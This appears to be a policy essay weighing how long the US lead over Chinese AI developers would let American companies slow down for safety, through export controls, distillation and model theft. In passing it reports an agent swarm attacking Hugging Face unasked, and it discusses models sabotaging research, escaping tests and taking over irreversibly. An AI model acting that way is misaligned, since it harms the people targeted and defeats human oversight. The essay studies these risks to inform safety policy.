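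### Anthropic's lead of 12 to 24 months

Anthropic's *2028*, published on 14 May 2026, estimated that American models were "at least several months ahead". It describes two scenarios for the year 2028. In one, the United States has tightened its controls and curbed distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so China does not match that year's new models until 2029 or 2030. In the other, the United States does too little, and Chinese models are a few months behind or level. Anthropic wants the longer lead mainly so that democracies can set the rules for AI. It also argues that a close race discourages caution.

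Anthropic does not show how it arrived at a lead of 12 to 24 months. IFP's calculation supports the lower end if distillation stops completely and the compute ratio stays at 16. By the same rule, the ratio of 11 that Anthropic cites for a world with tighter controls gives only 11 months. An 18-month lead would require a ratio of about 50, which is the current ratio of American to Chinese chip production. To reach it, Chinese companies would have to lose nearly all access to American chips, including the ones they already own, or those chips would have to become a small share of their total computing power. A two-year lead would require a ratio of more than 160.

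Anthropic also expects a longer lead because American companies will use their better models to speed up their own research. That could lengthen the lead if the gains went mostly to the leaders. But if progress sped up for everyone, the same compute ratio would give a lead of fewer months, as the nine-month result with Amodei's growth rates shows.

The claim also depends on controls that work better than those of the past few years. The restrictions on chipmaking machines have held up best. Since 2019 the American and Dutch governments have stopped ASML, the only company that makes the most advanced machines, from selling them to China, and Chinese factories still cannot make the best chips. Restrictions on the chips themselves have repeatedly had gaps, starting with the H800, which the American government took a year to ban. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC then illicitly made chips for China.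 According to ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, these gave China computing power equal to about a million H100s before a stricter rule arrived in January 2025. Restricted companies also built bridges to unrestricted neighbouring buildings to use the equipment inside.

Prosecutors have since charged a co-founder of Supermicro, an American server maker, and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. The American government has also loosened its export rules, approving sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China in January 2026. Beijing told Chinese companies to hold off on buying the chip, so for a time Chinese policy limited those sales more than American policy did.

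Enforcement can work when it targets a particular route. After Washington threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent. The record since 2022 suggests that officials can close a known loophole, usually a year or more after companies start using it, and that companies then look for another. Anthropic's longer lead would require the US government to close several loopholes at once and keep them closed until 2028. If it does, a lead of about a year is possible, but two years looks unlikely.

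*America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis, argues that any attempt to keep advanced AI from China will fail within a few years and may persuade authoritarian governments to build frontier AI without American help. This is a weaker objection to Anthropic's plan than it sounds, since Anthropic expects China to catch up with each American model within two years. But the lead would end sooner if the controls led China to build its own chips and data industry faster.

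In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian doubted that a longer lead would make Americans more willing to slow down. People in Washington had told her that stricter export controls and less distillation would make them comfortable with slowing down. When she asked how far ahead the United States had to be, nobody gave her a clear answer.

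## How long each lead would let American developers slow down

The lead American developers need depends on how long they want to slow down and how far ahead they want to be afterwards. With a seven-month lead, the average gap that Epoch AI measured, they could stop for six months and resume one month ahead of their Chinese rivals. With the two-year lead that Aschenbrenner wanted, they would resume a year and a half ahead after the same six-month pause.

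### Five leads and the delay each would allow

The table shows the same calculation for those two leads and three others. Two months is the low end of Zhang Yaqin's estimate, four is the smallest gap Epoch AI found, and 13 is IFP's estimate of the gap without distillation. All numbers are in months, and a minus sign means the rival is ahead.

| Lead | Lead left after a six-month halt | Time at half speed until the rival draws level | A quarter of the lead |
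|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −4 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 4 | −2 | 8 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 1.75 |
| 13 | 7 | 26 | 3.25 |
| 24 | 18 | 48 | 6 |

The calculation assumes that both countries were progressing steadily and equally fast before the slowdown, and that the rival carries on at that pace. A leader at half speed then loses half a month of its lead every month, so the lead lasts for twice its length. More generally, a leader running at a fraction *v* of its usual speed has this long before the rival draws level:

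time = lead / (1 − *v*)

At three-quarters speed, a seven-month lead would last 28 months.

A slowdown can last longer than a halt and still delay development by the same amount. If American developers worked at half speed for 14 months, they would make seven months of progress, which is the same delay as stopping for seven months. The two would allow different safety work, because researchers can study one system thoroughly during a halt, whereas during a slowdown they also get newer models to study and have to keep up with them.

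The last column assumes that developers keep three-quarters of the lead in reserve, because the two best-known examples both do. Aschenbrenner suggested a delay of perhaps six months out of two years. Amodei used the same numbers in a ChinaTalk interview that Schneider (2025) posted on 5 February 2025, two weeks after DeepSeek released R1. If the United States was two years ahead, Amodei said, it might spend six months of that making its own systems safe and still be in front. If the two countries were level, he said, the United States would have to worry both that China's AI was unsafe and that China would use it to dominate, a dilemma "where there are no options".

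Amodei also explained why he preferred export controls to going faster. A country can stay ahead by accelerating, but the faster it goes, the less time it has to be careful. Restricting its rival's chip supply lengthens the lead without reducing that time. He admitted that the attempt might be futile.

Neither man derived the one-quarter figure, and nothing suggests that a quarter of the lead is the right amount to use. With the gaps people have measured, it would allow only a short delay. A seven-month lead would allow less than eight weeks. The three-month delay that officials argue over in Aschenbrenner's story would require a lead of at least a year.

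In 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt set out four plans, lettered A to D, for different amounts of political will to reduce the risk from AI. Plan C assumes that a responsible company is in front but has little time. *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, which summarises a draft by two researchers, describes a version in which the leader is one to 12 months ahead of its nearest competitor. The company keeps improving its models until they can take over both AI research and safety research. Then it pauses and uses most of its lead to make them trustworthy before handing them the work. It saves a little time so that the AIs can be careful afterwards.

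If "most" means three-quarters, a seven-month lead would allow a pause of just over five months, three times as long as with Amodei's proportion. But the researchers write that AI taking over against human wishes is "arguably the most likely outcome" of Plan C, and they recommend the plan only as the best use of limited time.

Plan C also takes American competitors into account, so a company seven months ahead of China but only one month ahead of another American company has one month it can use to slow down.

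### Amodei's "extra year or two"

In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* asked the whole industry to slow down. Two things had changed his mind. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors (recursive self-improvement). Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

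He thought slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the dangers of powerful models from the weak ones of the time. By 2026 he thought they could learn a great deal. He was not asking developers to stop training models, but he wrote that if slowing down gave them "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, and they used the time for alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

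But in the same essay he wrote that pacing would be "limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes", in a passage that Qian quotes. If American companies slowed by more than that lead, Chinese projects would pull ahead.

The measured lead of seven months is five months short of the one extra year he hoped for and 17 months short of two. A 13-month lead would allow a one-year delay with a month to spare, while a two-year delay would use up all of a 24-month lead. If American developers kept three-quarters of their lead in reserve, as in Amodei's example from 2025, they would need to be four years ahead to delay for one year and eight years ahead to delay for two.

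Amodei's plan to close that difference has three steps. The first, which Anthropic adopted on its own, puts independent evaluators inside each company with the same access as employees. This adds no time, but it lets competitors check that a company is keeping its promise to slow down. The second is for AI companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. They would then not have to race one another, so they could use the national lead and not just their own, though the national lead wouldn't get any longer. Amodei warned that some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult and need government support.

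Other measures are meant to lengthen the lead. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei backed limits on selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, better protection against model theft, and action against distillation. Anthropic had claimed in May that such measures might produce a lead of 12 to 24 months, which matches his extra year or two. But Anthropic was describing 2028, and Amodei wanted companies to slow down before then. Slowing down for that long would also use up the entire lead.

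The third step, coordination with China and other authoritarian governments, is the only one that could let American developers slow down for longer than their lead. If both countries slowed down equally, neither would gain on the other, and the slowdown could last as long as the agreement did. Amodei's second year therefore depends either on export controls working better than they ever have or on China agreeing to slow down.

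### What changed in Amodei's second essay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed an American law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Most of his position on China stayed the same. He still considered a pause "infeasible and undesirable" and thought authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first. He wanted the United States to seek a safety agreement with China while "holding the line on export controls".

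By November, Amodei sounded more confident about the time available. In September he had presented the lead as a limit on how much the companies could slow down, but now he was using it as a reason they could. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he answered the objection about China by saying that the United States had other ways to restrain it and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. He asked for three bills: Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

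Both claims can be true, but what they mean in practice depends on which precautions count as reasonable. A seven-month lead is easily long enough for a six-week test but not for an extra year. Mowshowitz agreed with Amodei about China but called Anthropic's safety standard "woefully inadequate", so he would presumably want more time spent on safety.

### If Chinese developers slow down as well

The table assumes that Chinese developers would keep their usual pace during an American slowdown. This is probably its most pessimistic assumption, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models.

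The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* put the raw American lead at about four to eight months in August 2026. It estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted completely. For both estimates to be right, Chinese developers would have to slow to between a third and two-thirds of their usual speed once they had no new American models and methods to copy.

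This would change the seven-month row. If Chinese developers made seven months' worth of progress in a year, they would be moving at about 58 per cent of their usual speed. A six-month American halt would then shorten the lead by 3.5 months, and American developers would resume 3.5 months ahead instead of one month.

IFP's estimate gives some support for this. Chinese developers who lost American help part way through should need between the current seven months and IFP's 13 to catch up, and the AI Futures Project's year is near the top of that range. Chinese companies would not lose all the help at once, since they could keep distilling the American models already on sale and studying methods they already knew about.

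ChinaTalk applied this reasoning to two kinds of American slowdown in December 2026, and concluded that the United States could regulate its developers without waiting for an agreement with China. In the first kind, the government limits what companies put into research, such as computing power or the use of AI to automate the work. ChinaTalk expected this to take away a chunk of the lead but not all of it. Each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the last, so a company that gives up a large share of its chips loses less progress than one might expect.

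Under the 3.25-month rule, an American developer that gave up half its research compute would eventually lose 3.25 months of a seven-month lead, and one that gave up three-quarters would lose 6.5 months. The loss would occur once rather than every year.

The AI Futures Project has proposed a much larger cut. Companies would have to use at least 70 per cent of their compute to serve customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research, and publish the results of that research. That would leave at most 5 per cent for improving capabilities, but the group assumes that the published safety work would help capabilities about as much as another 5 per cent would. A company that now uses half its compute on capabilities would therefore fall to an effective tenth, a fivefold cut. By the same rule, this would set it back by about 7.5 months, slightly more than the whole measured lead.

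Even then, Chinese developers would probably not get far ahead, since copying alone cannot take them past the leader. If IFP's ratio of 16 is right, American developers would still have about three times as much research compute as their rivals after a fivefold cut. They would then end up between level and about five and a half months ahead, depending on how much Chinese developers copied. That is less favorable than ChinaTalk's conclusion suggests, but better than the table's result for a halt that set American developers back by the same amount.

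In ChinaTalk's second kind of slowdown, American companies would keep improving their models in private but wait longer to release each one, using the time for extra testing. If drafting off American models is worth about six months to Chinese developers and American companies wait six months longer, those developers lose about six months of new models to learn from. ChinaTalk expected the true gap to stay the same or grow. American companies would lose some revenue, though their customers would not necessarily switch to Chinese models.

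A policy like this would make the published gap harder to interpret. Suppose Chinese developers stayed seven months behind the best private American models, and American companies began waiting an extra six months to release theirs. Comparisons of public models would show a gap of one month, and officials might conclude that the delay had nearly erased the American lead.

Delaying a model's release doesn't slow the growth of capabilities either, as ChinaTalk acknowledges. The delay protects the public from an untested product but does little about models that cause harm inside the company or escape from a test. OpenAI was evaluating its agents when they attacked Hugging Face, so a later release would not have prevented the attack.

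*America First*, another article from 2026, also argued that the United States might slow down alone and keep its lead because its followers would slow too, and presented this as speculation. No country has tried it. The estimates of how much Chinese developers would slow all depend on the same few distillation experiments and on guesses about how much copying happens. If those estimates are double the true figure, a six-month halt would shrink a seven-month lead by nearly five months.

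### If AI speeds up the research

The table also assumes steady progress. Amodei thinks progress is already accelerating, and acceleration makes a lead in months hard to interpret.

Suppose American models reach a level at which they triple the speed of research. Chinese developers are seven months behind and will get the same boost when they reach that level. If American developers use the full boost, their models will be ahead by 21 months of ordinary progress when Chinese models reach that level. Both sides will then be moving at triple speed, so Chinese developers will need seven months to cover that distance, and the lead will still be seven months.

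Now suppose the American developers decline the boost for those seven months and continue at their old speed. The Chinese developers are no faster during that time, so they don't gain any ground. When they reach the boost, they are still seven months of ordinary progress behind, and published measurements, which look backward, would still put the gap at seven months. But the American developers have used up two-thirds of their safety slack, because at triple speed the Chinese developers can cover that distance in two and a third months.

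A speed limit on recursive self-improvement, like the one in Amodei's proposed law, would require something like this. It would still be worth having if the extra time improved safety enough, or if Chinese developers were unlikely to get the same boost. Their boost might be smaller because Chinese companies have far fewer chips on which to run AI researchers.

The AI Futures Project has suggested letting companies use an AI model for research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. The group likes the rule because it would delay when a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its aims. The rule would also slow progress most if AI turned out to speed up research a great deal. But nine months is longer than the measured lead. If the best Chinese model is as good as the American frontier was seven months ago, Chinese researchers could be using better AI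 assistants than American researchers were allowed to use, though they could run fewer of them.

Acceleration also affects when a delay is most useful. The AI Futures Project cares most about slowing down late, when the systems are more dangerous and can also do much of the safety research themselves. Plan C puts its pause late for similar reasons. In an AI Futures Project example, AI takes a year and a half at full speed to go from automating all coding to outperforming top human experts at nearly everything. A seven-month delay would lengthen that period by about two-fifths, and a year's delay by two-thirds.

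In the same example, going at full speed carries a 75 per cent chance that AI takes over irreversibly. A good system of risk limits could reduce this to about 40 per cent while keeping the United States ahead of China. The group chose these numbers for illustration and stresses that it is highly uncertain about them. Still, even people who favour American pacing seem to expect a lead of this size to make disaster considerably less likely, but not to make the transition safe.

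Waiting for the best moment to slow down is also risky, because a government that planned to act later might change its mind, or might not agree that the moment had come until it had passed. AI Futures Project members' median estimates for automated coding range from 2027 to 2030, and they disagree about whether companies should already be slowing down sharply. They all favour trying out moderate measures now, partly so that officials learn how to run them.

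### If China steals a model

Theft can erase any of the leads in the table, as Aschenbrenner feared. A country that steals the leader's newest model is then only as far behind as that model is old, whether it had been two months behind or 24, though it still needs the chips to run the model.

Because of this, American companies would lose less by slowing down in some ways. They do not yet have security that could keep out a determined government, and the AI Futures Project points out that if they race to build superhuman AI, China could have it almost as soon as they do. If they hold back capabilities while improving their security as fast as possible, they might have a longer lead when it matters most. The *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* similarly argues that when China advances mainly through leaked American models and algorithms, the leader loses almost nothing by slowing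 down early, and American companies could match the pace at which China would advance on its own.

This argument requires American companies to use the time to fix their security; otherwise they only postpone the theft. A late pause, as in Plan C, is especially exposed because the leader keeps its most capable model for months while it works on safety. ChinaTalk's longer wait before release carries the same risk. It gives Chinese developers less to distil, but a private model six months ahead of anything on sale is more valuable to steal.

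The case for American developers slowing down without China depends on how China keeps up. If it mostly distils public models, a longer wait before release helps the United States. If it steals unreleased ones, the wait gives thieves more time, so better security should come first.

### How far ahead is far enough?

Qian makes the most direct objection to putting off safety until America has a longer lead. She could get no clear answer in Washington about how large a lead would be enough, and concluded from the policies people support that their implicit answer is "the larger, the better". She argues that without a number, the promise to slow down after getting further ahead can put off regulation forever.

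Qian thinks people keep worrying about China whatever the measured gap, because their worries are not really based on the measurements. People who accept that Chinese models are months behind still cite China's engineers, electricity or data, or the popularity of its products. Qian asks whether each advantage could change who leads during a slowdown, and mostly concludes that it could not. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Abundant electricity helps a country run inefficient chips but cannot replace chips it does not have. Only about 1.1 per cent of web content is in Chinese, so developers in both countries train their models largely on the same, mostly Western, material.

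Her argument is convincing for a slowdown of several months but weaker for a longer one, since a country can train engineers and build factories over several years. But Amodei told ChinaTalk in 2025 that China would probably take 10 to 15 years to catch up in chips. If that is right, a slowdown of one or two years would be too short for new engineers and factories to matter much.

A planner could give Qian a number by adding up what the lead has to cover. Suppose the delay is six months and the United States wants to be three months ahead at the end. It should also allow for error, because a single release can change the gap suddenly. In May 2025, an update to DeepSeek's R1 cut it by nearly three months. Allowing another three months for error brings the needed lead to one year. Someone who thinks Chinese developers would slow to about half speed could subtract three months. Others would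 choose different amounts, but they could see where they disagreed.

President Trump rejected any slowdown. Kumari (2026) reported in *AI slow down* that he said the United States was ahead and must not lose its lead, because "whoever wins AI wins". On this view, no lead is long enough to justify slowing down, since any month given up makes losing more likely. Amodei made a similar point in 2025, telling ChinaTalk that people who warned that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down were "absolutely correct".

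The claim that any slowdown, however short, would give China the lead is wrong if the measured gap is even roughly right, because a delay of a few weeks would leave most of the American lead. The AI Futures Project says the United States could speed up again if China seemed about to take the lead, so it does not have to decide in advance how long to wait.

The more serious version of the objection is that the United States might not notice Chinese progress in time. It mostly learns how good Chinese models are when companies release them, and a government project might never release anything. Restarting would also take time if American companies had moved their chips to other work or lost researchers. These are good reasons to keep part of the lead in reserve, but they would justify keeping all of it only if Chinese developers were already about level, as the estimates of a two- or three-month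 lead come close to implying.

### The danger of the race itself

Some critics doubt that a longer lead would make anyone safer. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but argues that Amodei never shows how a lead in AI would turn into military domination. A country could be ahead in frontier models and behind in factories, robots or cyber defence. Bauschard asks what the advantage is in, whether the other side could counter it, and whether it would outlast the next model release.

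Those questions also affect the table, because the slack differs from one capability to another. If the greatest fear is a Chinese system that can break into American weapons and infrastructure, the relevant lead is in hacking. The UK AI Security Institute put that lead at four to seven months in summer 2026. If it is four months, a six-month halt would leave the United States two months behind in the skill it feared most, though still well ahead in others.

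Bauschard also argues that Amodei contradicts himself in the essay by warning that AI might escape human control, then treating it as an obedient tool of governments when he discusses China. This criticism is only partly fair, because in a passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects would take risks with alignment and that, even if they avoided disaster, they could use AI to dominate democracies.

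Bauschard's strongest point is that an overwhelming American lead could look to China like "a closing window". He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were close to AGI, they might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. The lead in the bottom row of the table would give American developers the most time for safety, but it would also give Chinese leaders the most reason to act before that time is up. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang made a similar argument for deterrence the year before Bauschard.

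An American slowdown might ease this fear, especially if China could see it happening. However, the United States would be sending mixed signals if it slowed down while restricting China's access to chips, and Beijing has paid more attention to the restrictions.

### Beijing's response

The newsletter writer Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, describing Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" and keep it out of global governance. This criticism had some basis, since Amodei wanted both to cooperate with China and to limit its access to chips. But a newspaper editorial is not a negotiating position, and by November Amodei was welcoming the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

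He had never expected much from a treaty. In 2025 he told ChinaTalk that he could imagine agreements making things perhaps 10 per cent safer, and that this was worth having. American companies must all obey the same laws, but no higher authority can enforce a promise between the two governments. He thought only truly convincing evidence of danger to both countries would change this, and told people who wanted a pause that producing it should be their first task. The Hugging Face attack helped to persuade him in 2026, but there is little sign so far that it persuaded Beijing to slow down.

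An international agreement would allow a much longer slowdown than any lead in the table. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States can gain at most about a year by slowing down unilaterally, but that an agreement could gain years and possibly decades. In its recommended scenario, *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Each side would need much better ways to check the other's data centres, and would have to worry about hidden ones. Many unused chips could also accumulate during a long agreement, which would make progress very fast if the agreement collapsed.

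If Beijing made looser chip controls a condition for joining an agreement, American leaders would have to choose between keeping a lead that might allow several months of delay and making an agreement that might allow several years. In November, Amodei favored keeping the controls.
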